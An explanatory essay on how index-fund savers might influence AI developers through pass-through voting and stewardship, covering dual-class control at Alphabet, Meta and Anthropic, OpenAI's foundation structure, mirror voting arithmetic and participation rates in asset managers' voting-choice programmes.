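# Pass-through voting and investor stewardship as channels for public input to AI developers

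## How savings become votes, and what would count as public input

Pass-through voting lets investors in a pooled fund direct how the fund votes their portion of its shares. Without it, the firm that runs the fund, called the asset manager, normally decides. Asset managers also write to companies and meet their executives to ask for changes, which is called engagement. Voting and engagement together make up stewardship, which is everything an investor does to influence the companies it owns.

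Pass-through voting and investor stewardship are part of corporate governance, the law and custom that determine who controls a company. They matter for artificial intelligence because several of the largest AI developers, including Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are public companies, and many people own a small stake in each through a pension or an index fund. Goswami (2025), in *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era*, counts more than 50 million investors at the fund manager Vanguard alone. If those people have opinions about how these companies should build AI, their shares seem to offer an existing way to communicate them to the companies.

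### From $10,000 to a vote at Microsoft

A saver here is someone who invests in shares only through a fund or pension. Suppose a saver puts $10,000 into the iShares Core S&P 500 ETF, an index fund run by BlackRock, the largest asset manager. An index fund buys the shares in a published list, in proportion to their weight in the list, which in this case covers about 500 large US companies. Even if the manager or the savers disapprove of a company, the fund cannot sell its shares for that reason. In return, the fee is very low, at 0.03% a year (iShares, 2026).

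Equibles' *iShares Core S&P 500 ETF* (2026) gives weights for 30 June 2026 that put about $584 of the $10,000 in Alphabet, $429 in Microsoft, $361 in Amazon and $192 in Meta. Almost a sixth of the money is therefore in these four AI developers. About $259 of the Alphabet holding is in non-voting shares.

A saver in an S&P 500 fund does not yet own any Anthropic shares through it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in mid-November 2026, and an index rule could keep it out of S&P 500 funds for at least twelve months (Terzo, 2026, *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*). A saver whose fund tracks the Nasdaq-100 will own a piece much sooner, because Anthropic joins that index on 21 December (MarketWatch, 2026, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*). Neither saver chose whether to own Anthropic, because index providers' rules determine which AI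 developers an index fund holds.

Legally, the saver owns about thirteen shares of the fund. The fund is a separate entity with its own board, and it owns the Microsoft shares and the right to vote them. It gives that right to the asset manager by contract. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s December 2026 *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, the manager's client is the fund, and the fund's board decides how much voting authority the manager gets. A manager that accepts this authority owes the fund a duty of care (to understand the fund's objectives and vote in its best interest) and a duty of loyalty (to disclose conflicts of interest and obtain consent to them). The manager and the fund may also agree that the manager won't vote at all.

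No one in that chain is obliged to ask the saver. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary case, in which the manager dictates the fund's votes without input from investors. In theory, the boards of different funds could adopt different voting policies, which are written rules set in advance for how to vote on each kind of question. At Vanguard, every fund board adopts the policy of the firm's own stewardship team. A saver with a workplace pension is even further removed from the vote, since trustees or an employer usually choose the funds on offer.

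Large institutions have long been able to avoid this problem. An asset owner, which is an institution such as a pension fund or endowment that invests on behalf of savers, can ask a manager to hold its assets in a separately managed account. The asset owner then has a proprietary interest in the shares and can vote them or delegate the vote. Pooled funds, which mix many investors' money on the same terms, did not come with this option before pass-through voting, so an investor had to be large enough to have its own account to get a say over votes. Gomtsian and Gosling (2026), in *The Emergence of Pass-Through Voting and its Implications for Shareholder Stewardship*, recall that British pension trustees complained in 2016 about managers refusing to let pension funds vote unless they held a separate account.

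### What shareholders decide, and what they never see

Shareholders elect the directors and vote on executive pay, though in the United States the pay votes are advisory. They approve mergers, the sale of all or most of the company's assets, and its dissolution. They also vote on changes to the charter, the company's founding document, but the board normally has to propose these changes first. Finally, they vote on shareholder proposals, which are requests that one shareholder puts to all the others and that usually do not bind the board. Goswami gives the simple example of a vote on whether Spirit AeroSystems, an aircraft-parts maker, should have to disclose its political contributions.

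Even this modest instrument is under threat in the United States. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC proposes to withdraw the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave their role to state law and each company's own documents.

Directors and executives decide, without a shareholder vote, whether to release a model, how large a training run should be, which tests to carry out before launch, and whether to sell to an army. Shareholders can influence these decisions only indirectly, by replacing the directors with others who would decide differently or by passing a proposal that asks for a report or a policy, which the board may decline to adopt. Shareholders can therefore vote on an opinion such as "no release without outside testing" only after someone turns it into a proposal or a campaign against a director.

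### The firms that cast the votes

Vanguard alone faces about 170,000 votes a year at 13,000 companies, according to Brav and colleagues. No stewardship team can study each vote, so investors buy voting recommendations and voting policies from proxy advisers, mainly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces the rise of proxy advisers to regulation. In 1988 the US Department of Labor wrote, in a letter known as the Avon Letter, that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them. The SEC built on the idea in a 2003 rule, managers gradually took to voting every share they could, and proxy advisers sold them services for doing so. Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees asset managers, criticizes the advisers as a small oligopoly with power over companies in which they need not own any shares.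 Gomtsian and Gosling describe the same service as a cost-effective aid to voting on thousands of resolutions. The disagreement matters for pass-through voting because the same few firms write most of the policies from which savers choose.

The largest managers of index funds are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three. Together they control around 20% of the average S&P 500 company, according to Goswami. Their share of the votes cast is larger, because other holders often do not vote. *Kennedy, colleagues introduce INDEX Act to return shareholder voting power* (Office of Sen. John Kennedy, 2022) quotes a figure of nearly a quarter of all votes cast at annual meetings. When a company's management and a dissident investor compete for votes, Goswami writes, the side that wins over the Big Three usually wins. The Big Three also hold large stakes in several competing AI developers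 at once, which economists call common ownership.

Brav and colleagues present arguments for and against this concentration. A manager with a large stake has more reason to spend money on stewardship than someone who holds thirteen fund shares. A dissident investor, or a company with a difficult decision to explain, can talk to a handful of people instead of millions. But they also quote the legal scholar John Coates, who considered the prospect of twelve people potentially controlling most of the economy a legitimacy problem "of the first order".

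### Why managers began to hand votes back

The idea of giving the votes to savers is older than the index-fund giants. The SEC considered it in the late 1970s and early 1980s but dropped it, partly because the technology did not exist. In Britain, some managers quietly offered it to favoured clients. Gomtsian and Gosling interviewed 46 executives from 33 organisations in the UK market, and one executive had been involved in offering the service as early as 1996. Yet in 2016 managers were still publicly citing legal barriers and high costs. In 2021 a government taskforce did not go as far as recommending pass-through voting, and proposed instead that managers let pension schemes state an "expression of wishes". The British record shows that the service was possible, but not that it could be extended cheaply or easily to millions of people.

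Gomtsian and Gosling argue that when stewardship dealt with matters like the independence of directors, investors mostly agreed, so it made little difference who cast the votes. Investors disagreed once stewardship extended to climate and social questions. A small manager can take a side on these questions and attract clients who share it, but a manager with tens of millions of clients cannot.

Some scholars argued that the Big Three did too little. They reasoned that an index fund that pays to improve a company also benefits every rival that tracks the same index, so none has much reason to pay, and that a manager may go easy on companies that are also its clients. Campaigners for environmental and social causes ranked managers by their voting records and also concluded that they did too little. Critics on the American right said managers did too much, and with other people's money. Brav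 and colleagues recount how BlackRock's chief executive urged companies to serve a social purpose and limit climate risk, how the other two followed, and how Republican-led states then began to pass laws against managers that boycotted oil and gas.

BlackRock moved first, announcing in October 2021 that from January 2022 institutional clients would be able to choose how to vote about 40% of the $4.8 trillion it then managed in index shares. *Expanding Proxy Voting Choice* (McCombe, Ramji and Boss, 2021) reproduces the letter to clients. A client could vote by its own policy, pick a ready-made policy from a proxy adviser, or leave the vote to BlackRock's stewardship team, which was the default. Only clients with separate accounts could vote on a single resolution or company of their choice. BlackRock pointed out that 7 million British pension savers had money in the eligible pooled funds,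 but the choice went to the institutions that invested for them rather than to the savers themselves.

In May 2022 Republican senators introduced the INDEX Act, which would have made pass-through voting compulsory for index funds. Any manager with more than 1% of a company's votes would have had to follow the instructions of the funds' investors and, in most cases, leave shares without instructions unvoted. The law firm White & Case noted that the bill had a dozen further Republican sponsors and no Democratic support, and Congress did not pass it. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *INvestor Democracy is EXpected Act*, 2025). By then Vanguard and State Street had set up programmes without any law requiring them, open to individuals as well as institutions. Vanguard's had 507,000 participants by 31 July 2026, according to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with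 passive clients* (Almazora, 2026).

In such a programme, if savers with 3% of a fund's money choose a policy that supports a proposal, the fund votes 3% of its shares in favour and the manager decides how to vote the rest. Under mirror voting, which the SEC's December guidance also permits, the manager instead votes the fund's shares in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders vote theirs, so the savers' views do not affect how the fund votes.

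BlackRock says in *Working to expand proxy voting choice for our clients* that it offers pass-through voting because the money belongs to its clients and the choice should too. Gomtsian and Gosling report another common view, that pass-through voting is a convenient way for large managers to avoid controversy by shifting responsibility for votes elsewhere. Both explanations can be true. But a manager that mainly wants to avoid blame only needs to offer the choice, and has much less reason to care whether savers use it or whether the options match their views.

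### Whose input, and how to tell

People who praise or attack these programmes often judge them by different aims. One aim is to represent savers, so that votes match the wishes of those whose money is at stake. Another is to represent the public, which includes everyone whom AI affects, whether or not they have savings. Voting by shareholding suits the second aim poorly, partly because a person with $1 million in the fund counts a hundred times as much as one with $10,000. The Kennedy announcement mixes the two aims. It refers to what "the American people" deserve and promises to "democratize corporate governance", but the bill concerned only people with money in index funds.

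A third aim is to make better decisions, which can conflict with the first. A manager's staff may know things about a company that its savers do not, so savers who take back their votes gain representation but lose some of that knowledge. Brav and colleagues think it implausible that individuals in mutual funds would make voting better informed, and conclude that the programmes should aim to match votes to preferences. Gomtsian and Gosling add another drawback: a manager that no longer controls all its votes may have less influence in private meetings with the company. The loss of knowledge is a serious worry for an AI developer's release decisions, because they are technical. It is less serious for questions of value, such as how much risk to strangers a company may run for profit, because a stewardship team has no special expertise in them.

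A channel meets the first aim, carrying savers' views, only if different views would have led the developer to act differently. Suppose 70% of savers want outside testing before a model's release, and the developer does the testing. If it would have done the same with 30% in favour, the channel did not carry their views. The test applies to savers collectively, since no single $10,000 holding decides anything. It does not require a lost vote, or any vote, because a board that changes course when it expects to lose has responded to its shareholders. Having 507,000 participants is not enough to pass the test, because a count of participants doesn't show what any company did. Nobody can observe what a developer would have done with different savers, so the evidence has to come from comparisons, such as close votes or similar companies under different pressure.

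Between the saver and the developer there are five places where a view can get lost:

1. Asking. The manager may never ask the saver, or the saver may not answer.
2. Translation. The saver has an opinion about AI, but the form offers a general voting policy written for thousands of companies, and the policy may vote against what the saver wants.
3. The ballot. If nobody manages to put the question to shareholders, there is nothing to vote on.
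4. Counting. The votes may be too few to change the result, or the rules may give other people's shares more weight.
5. The company's response. The board can ignore an advisory vote, or answer it with a report that alters nothing.

If one step is blocked, a saver's view goes no further, however well the other steps work. Counting is the first step to check because some AI developers have dual-class shares, in which certain shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. Where the founders can decide every vote by themselves, consulting savers carefully makes little difference to the result.

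## Where shareholders can outvote the people who run AI developers

Outside shareholders, meaning everyone except the founders or insiders who control a company, can win a vote at Microsoft and Amazon. At Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, they lose whenever the founders vote together against them. At OpenAI, a charity chooses the board, regardless of what the other owners want. At the founder-controlled companies, a vote against the founders can usually only show the board what other owners think.

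### One vote per share at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon each give every share one vote, and no founder at either holds close to a majority of the votes. A shareholder proposal passes if it wins more than half the votes cast. The board may still decline to act on it, but the shareholders who supported it can then vote the directors out.

Index funds also have more voting power at Microsoft than at a founder-controlled company such as Meta. Libbey (2026), in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*, puts Mark Zuckerberg's holding in Meta at roughly 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes, which leaves everyone else with 87% of the shares and 39% of the votes. The Big Three own about 20% of the average S&P 500 company. A stake of that size would carry 20% of the votes at Microsoft and about 9% at Meta. A saver who directs part of an index fund's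 votes therefore has less than half as much say at Meta as at Microsoft for the same share of the company.

### Founder control at Alphabet and Meta

Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, held 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting, and that Zuckerberg held 60.8% at Meta's. According to the same report, the founders own less than 20% of each company's economic value. Their shares carry ten votes each, compared with one for an ordinary share. Alphabet also has non-voting shares, which make up more than two-fifths of an S&P 500 fund's holding in the company.

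A founder majority decides director elections as well as shareholder proposals, so outside shareholders cannot credibly threaten to remove a director who ignores them. Alphabet's founder majority is smaller than Meta's, however, and is split between two people. If the two hold roughly equal numbers of votes, a campaign backed by most outside shareholders would need to win over only one of them.

Founders at both companies have also used their voting majority to approve plans that would prolong their control. In 2012 Page and Brin proposed a class of Google shares with no votes, which the company could issue without weakening their control. According to Libbey, more than 85% of the ordinary Class A votes cast went against the plan, but it passed because the founders' shares carried ten votes each. Shareholders sued. Google settled in 2013, offering extra governance protections and possible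 compensation, and issued the shares the following year. Facebook (now Meta) tried the same thing in 2016. Holders of more than 70% of the shares with no ties to Zuckerberg voted against the plan, but his own votes approved it, and shareholders again sued. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial.

In October 2026 Meta returned to the idea without holding a shareholder meeting. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) informed shareholders that seven entities in the Chan Zuckerberg group, which together held 56.1% of the votes, had already approved a non-voting Class C by written consent. The change takes effect on 19 January 2027, when shareholders will receive one Class C share for each share they hold. A committee of independent directors recommended the plan unanimously. Libbey reports that the independent directors had first asked for terms that would eventually end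 Zuckerberg's special voting control, and that he refused.

Non-voting shares matter more at an AI developer than at most companies because AI developers need so much money. If Meta had paid for data centres by selling ordinary shares, each sale would have reduced Zuckerberg's percentage of the votes. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, reports that the company could have raised about $700 billion that way before he lost his majority. Though the prospect was distant, founder control might have ended this way without the founder's consent. Meta can now raise the money by selling non-voting Class C shares, which will not change his percentage.

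### How to read a defeated proposal

At their 2026 meetings, shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on proposals to end the dual-class structure and give every share one vote. The proposals received 26.5% of the votes at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet. Those look like clear defeats, but the founders' votes are in the totals. A short formula removes them:

outside support = s / (1 − f)

Here *s* is the proportion of all votes in favour and *f* is the insiders' proportion of the votes. The formula assumes that everyone votes and that all insiders vote against. Every vote in favour then comes from outside shareholders, who have 1 − *f* of the votes.

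- Meta: 0.265 / (1 − 0.608) = 0.265 / 0.392, or about 68%.
- Alphabet: 0.312 / (1 − 0.529) = 0.312 / 0.471, or about 66%.

So about two-thirds of the outside votes at each company favoured ending the structure that defeated the proposal. Glass Lewis also finds that most independent shareholders at both companies supported the change.

Without founder votes, any proposal can get at most 39.2% of the vote at Meta or 47.1% at Alphabet, even if every outside shareholder supports it. If it gets more than half of that maximum, 19.6% at Meta or 23.6% at Alphabet, most outside shareholders support it.

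Neither assumption holds exactly. Some outside shareholders do not vote, which makes the formula understate support among those who do. If outside shareholders at Meta cast only 80% of their votes, 26.5% of the total vote would mean 78% support among those who voted. Overestimating the insiders' votes makes the formula overstate outside support. If the only certain opponents at Meta were the entities that signed October's written consent, with 56.1% of the votes, outside support would be 60%. The estimate moves by about ten points either way but stays above half.

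The formula cannot measure savers' opinions. The 68% at Meta mostly reflects how asset managers and other institutions voted.

Meta could make the calculation unnecessary by publishing voting results for each class of share. A 2026 proposal asked it to do so, and nearly half of the outside vote supported it, according to Glass Lewis.

A defeated vote can still inform a board. Directors might take 26.5% support for equal votes as a minority interest, but if they work out that it is 68% of the outside vote, they know they are acting against most of the investors who don't control the company. The outside vote can also matter in court. Libbey notes that Delaware law has long treated approval by disinterested shareholders as a safeguard in some transactions with a controlling shareholder, and a company that has lost that vote cannot point to it. Facebook's retreat in 2017 is the best example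 of a defeated outside majority getting its way. But Google's outside shareholders had opposed the same idea by a wider margin, and Google still issued the shares, so a large opposing vote was not enough by itself. In both cases, shareholders had to sue before they got anything.

In 2016, the directors could at least see how outside shareholders had voted. In October 2026, Meta used a written consent and did not ask outside shareholders to vote, so there was no count for the directors to see.

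### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each in an offering of 980 million, and trading began on 19 November 2026. Buyers in that offering paid about $81 billion and received no control over the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
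|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
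| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Suppose a shareholder asks Anthropic to commit to outside testing before every model release. Class A shareholders, who will include index funds once Anthropic joins the indexes they track, can vote on the proposal. Even if every Class A share is voted in favour, the proposal gets only 49.9% of the vote, and the founders decide the result with their single share. Anthropic told buyers that their votes would generally not change the result of a shareholder vote or the choice of directors, in a passage quoted by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

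Anthropic's founders have more secure control than Zuckerberg had before his new share class. The founder share carries 50.1% of the vote regardless of how many new Class A shares Anthropic sells or how much of the company the founders own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do that without losing their majority. For now, each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Those votes come out of the other 49.9%, so outside shareholders hold less than that, and *f* in the outside-support formula should be above 50.1% for Anthropic.

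Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, uses the final prospectus to show that the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors through its Class T share, although one of the four needs an additional approval. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the founders' 50.1% and the trust's four seats should not be added together because they apply to different votes. Public shareholders cannot fill any of the seven seats on their own.

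The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Trustees have no financial interest in the company and do not manage it or set its strategy. They serve renewable one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote. A saver who disagrees with the trust's choice of directors cannot vote on those directors or on the trustees.

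One rule could still let Class A holders decide a question. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, so do 60% of the founder share's votes, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. This form of mirror voting gives outside shareholders more power. But savers can't rely on it, because with seven founders, a yes-or-no question on which everyone takes a side always produces a majority of at least four. The rule would apply only if someone abstained, or if a departure left an even number who divided equally.

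Founder control can also end, because the founder share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide the general vote and choose three directors, while the trust would still choose the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company after that. Until then, on his reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. That would make the employees' Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits, more useful in a dispute about Anthropic's direction than a large public shareholding.

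### OpenAI and xAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that houses OpenAI's business. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, say that the nonprofit's directors choose their own successors. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. Fried and Reiter add that the Foundation's safety committee can block the company's actions on safety and security, and that the company's directors must disregard investors' interests entirely on those matters.

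The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's board does not depend on how much equity it owns. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, but only the Foundation appoints the board, which it does through a special Class N share. (At Anthropic, Class N is the non-voting class.) The Foundation could sell all its equity and still control the board (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) values that equity at about $140 billion at the end of 2025, excluding rights to further shares.

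OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and said it had not settled the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). If the Class N share survives a listing, savers could own part of OpenAI through their funds but have no say in choosing its directors. Public authorities have more influence over the company than shareholders. California's attorney general approved its 2025 restructuring on condition that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine charity. Bracy, whose coalition campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, writes that the attorney general's office has confirmed an ongoing investigation.

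xAI, which develops the Grok models, has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. A saver therefore cannot vote on xAI separately. SpaceX listed in June 2026 with a dual-class structure that gives Elon Musk shares with extra votes, so any proposal about Grok would go to the shareholders of a rocket company in which Musk has far more votes per share than they do. Listed US companies report their insiders' voting power in the documents they send out before each annual meeting, and that percentage is the *f* to use in the formula.

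### Why shares in a backer are not votes in the developer

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. Someone who saves in an S&P 500 fund owns a little of both companies and so, indirectly, a little of Anthropic, but this gives them no vote at Anthropic. Amazon's executives, not its shareholders, decide what to do with its Anthropic shares. Even the executives have no general vote, because the shares are Class N. If Amazon sold them to an unconnected buyer, they would generally become Class A shares, but they would then share the same 49.9% of the vote with all other Class A shares.

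The same goes for several of Anthropic's suppliers. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a TSMC company bought $26 billion of shares, also all Class N, in a private sale alongside the listing. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI is larger than the Foundation's but does not let Microsoft appoint the board.

Corporate backers have other kinds of leverage. Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that cover when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, although Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. Microsoft's role at OpenAI in November 2023 suggests how much influence a backer can have without board seats. After the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors reversed the decision.

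This leaves savers with an indirect route. Outside shareholders can win a vote at Amazon, which they cannot expect to do at Anthropic, and they could ask Amazon to report on the safety conditions it attaches to the computing power it sells to Anthropic. This would affect Anthropic only if Amazon were willing to act and Anthropic needed Amazon more than it objected to the conditions.

### The case for keeping investors out

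Founder control has a financial defence unrelated to safety. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, credits Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders with using their extra votes to pay for decade-long bets that succeeded, but adds that the same power has protected failure in many other companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on US technology listings since 1980. Companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap doesn't prove that founder control caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies are probably the ones who can demand such terms. But it is hard to argue from these figures that investors generally lose money by accepting those terms.

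The main argument for limiting investors' power at OpenAI and Anthropic is safety. A developer may have to delay a profitable model because it is dangerous, and directors who owe their seats to investors will find that hard. Fried and Reiter break this reasoning into three beliefs: that the company should be run partly for the benefit of society, that directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to do that, and that independent guardians with the power to override investors can. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are guardians in this sense.

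Fried and Reiter's reply concentrates on the third belief. They call the guardians "agents without principals", because nobody outside can replace them or reward them for pursuing the mission well. The usual worry is that such guardians will do too little to protect the mission, because the company needs investors' money and commercial partners, its staff own shares, and a board with no financial power of its own will give in to the pressure. Fried and Reiter think guardians can also do too much, and damage the mission as well as the investors.

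Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried and Reiter read OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same way. In their account, the directors removed Altman at least partly for safety reasons and nearly wiped out the investors. Altman then returned, most of the directors lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers left to start competing companies.

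Two failures among the three companies they identify are reason for caution but too few to establish a pattern. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. It is hard to say whether OpenAI became less safe because the directors acted or because they failed, since nobody knows what the company would have done if the dismissal had stood.

As a remedy, Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians. Anthropic had one when they wrote in May 2026, before the listing and the founder share. A kill switch would make guardians answer to investors rather than the public, and most of the votes would belong to institutions with a duty to seek returns. It would carry savers' views on safety only if savers directed the votes and cared about something besides the share price. There is little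 sign of that so far. Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta want equal votes but have given far less support to proposals about AI itself. If the founders gave up their extra votes, power would pass first to asset managers who have mostly voted with the board on AI.

Even so, insulation shuts out savers who want a developer to be more careful as well as investors who want faster releases. If Anthropic's founders and trustees lowered their safety standards, public shareholders could not stop them or replace a single director, even if they all voted together. Savers would have to rely on the founders' and trustees' judgment, or on pressure from employees, courts and regulators.

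## How fund savers are asked, and how many answer

At Microsoft and Amazon, where outside shareholders can win a vote, a saver's opinion affects the result only if the asset manager asks for it and the saver replies. The Big Three now let far more people choose a voting policy than two years ago, but few individuals do. At Vanguard, investors with about 4% of the eligible money had chosen one by July 2026. At BlackRock, which mostly serves institutions, the figure was about 23%.

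### From the invitation to the vote

Vanguard runs the largest programme for individuals. A saver who holds a Vanguard index fund in an account at Vanguard logs in and picks one of five voting policies. The choice applies to every participating fund in that account, and the saver can change it at any time (Vanguard, *Investor Choice*).

Savers who hold the same fund through another broker have to choose a voting policy through Broadridge, a company that delivers voting papers to shareholders. According to Brav and colleagues, these savers got an email or a postcard directing them to a Broadridge website. Since March 2026 they have been able to choose a policy on ProxyVote, the Broadridge site where, according to Vanguard, tens of millions of people already vote on shares they own directly. The choice may have no effect if Broadridge has no record of what the saver owns.

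The five options are:

- the fund's own policy
- the recommendations of each company's board
- a "wealth-focused" policy from the proxy adviser Egan-Jones
- an environmental, social and governance (ESG) policy from Glass Lewis
- mirror voting

Vanguard never asks savers what they think about AI or any particular company. In the 2025 US voting season, the policies determined votes on nearly 14,000 ballot items at 1,300 meetings, according to Vanguard (2025). A saver selects one policy for all of them and cannot pick one for Microsoft and another for other companies.

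The Big Three all require savers to opt in. If a saver does nothing, the fund votes that saver's portion by its own policy.

The fund then splits its votes. Suppose it owns 1,000,000 Microsoft shares and has lent 40,000 of them to other investors. It cannot vote the lent shares, so it has 960,000 votes. If savers with 2% of the fund's money chose the board's recommendations and savers with 1% chose the Glass Lewis policy, the fund casts 19,200 votes as Microsoft's board recommends, 9,600 as Glass Lewis recommends and the remaining 931,200 by its own policy. Microsoft receives all these votes from a single shareholder, the fund, some for and some against.

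Each company sets a record date, which fixes who may vote at its next meeting. Brav and colleagues found that Vanguard voted more of the funds' shares under its own policy at companies with early record dates, because some savers had made their choice too late to count.

Savers in a workplace pension may never be asked to choose a voting policy, because the people who run the plan can choose one for everyone instead of letting members decide. Nearly 80 employers and other plan sponsors have joined Vanguard's programme, and their plans cover more than a million people, according to Vanguard (2026). In 2025 the plans that joined covered just over 100,000. Some of those million savers may have chosen for themselves, but for the rest the employer or other sponsor now decides instead of the asset manager. Brav and colleagues suggest, admitting that the thought is cynical, that this could help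 explain why the policy of following company boards is popular, since companies choose the policy for their own plans.

### Menus, custom policies and single votes

Choosing from a menu like Vanguard's takes little effort, but it limits investors' ability to express an unusual view. Other designs give investors more control by letting them write their own voting policy for the manager to apply, or vote on each resolution as it comes up.

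BlackRock still lets only clients with separately managed accounts vote on individual items. Institutions in certain pooled funds can use their own voting policy, and other eligible institutions choose from 16 policies by Egan-Jones, Glass Lewis and ISS. Individuals in the US retail programme choose from a shorter list, which according to Brav and colleagues has seven outside policies plus BlackRock's own.

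If a proposal asks Amazon to report on the safety conditions it attaches to the computing power it sells to Anthropic, a saver with a menu of policies cannot vote on it and can only pick a policy and hope its author agrees. An institution with item-by-item voting can support the proposal, but its staff first have to notice it among thousands of others. A custom policy avoids both problems. A pension fund could write a rule such as "support any proposal asking an AI developer for outside testing before release", and the manager would apply it every year at every company without anyone at the fund reading a ballot. This is probably the best of the designs for expressing a specific view about AI, but only investors large enough to write a policy, or pay for one, can use it.

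Brav and colleagues argue against offering savers a longer menu of policies because few people will read even a short one. Adding policies to suit more opinions also makes the menu harder to use, and may put people off choosing at all.

### What mirror voting does to a result

Suppose a company's other shareholders cast 1,000 votes on a proposal, 600 for and 400 against. A fund with 200 shares mirrors them by casting 120 votes for and 80 against. The total is then 720 for and 480 against, so support stays at 60%.

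The same holds for any numbers. If a proportion *s* of the other *N* votes are in favour and the fund adds *M* votes in the same proportion, support is:

(sN + sM) / (N + M) = s

If the fund had cast all 200 votes against the proposal, support would have been exactly half, 600 out of 1,200, and the proposal would have failed. By mirroring, the fund leaves the decision to the other shareholders.

Not voting would also have left support at 60%. Mirroring and not voting can produce different outcomes when a decision needs more than half of all existing shares, as many changes to a company's charter do. With 1,200 shares, a change needs 601 votes, so it fails with 600 if the fund doesn't vote and passes with 720 if the fund mirrors.

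It also matters whom the fund copies, especially at a company with dual-class shares. The 2026 proposal at Meta to give every share one vote got 26.5% of all votes but about 68% of the outside vote. A fund that mirrored every vote would mostly be copying Mark Zuckerberg and would cast about a quarter of its votes in favour. Vanguard's policy is to copy other holders of the same security. At Meta that should mean ordinary shareholders rather than the owner of the ten-vote shares, so the fund would cast closer to two-thirds of its votes in favour. This adds weight to the outside shareholders' side, so it is not neutral. The copy is also approximate, because Vanguard uses the votes in Broadridge's network on the day before the meeting and misses any that arrive later.

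Savers show almost no interest in this option. By value, mirror voting made up 1% of the selections at Vanguard in 2026.

### Institutions take part, individuals mostly do not

Headline figures for these programmes are hard to compare because some managers count people, others count money, and the group of eligible investors keeps growing. The table lists each amount beside the total money eligible on the same date.

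| Programme | Eligible | Taking part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, 30 June 2026 | $3.96 trillion | $923 billion | 23% |
| Vanguard, 31 July 2026 | about $4 trillion | $151 billion | about 4% |
| Vanguard, July 2025 (eight funds) | $264 billion | nearly $9 billion | about 3% |
| – held directly at Vanguard | $63 billion | $6 billion | 9% |
| – held elsewhere (by subtraction) | $201 billion | about $3 billion | about 1.5% |

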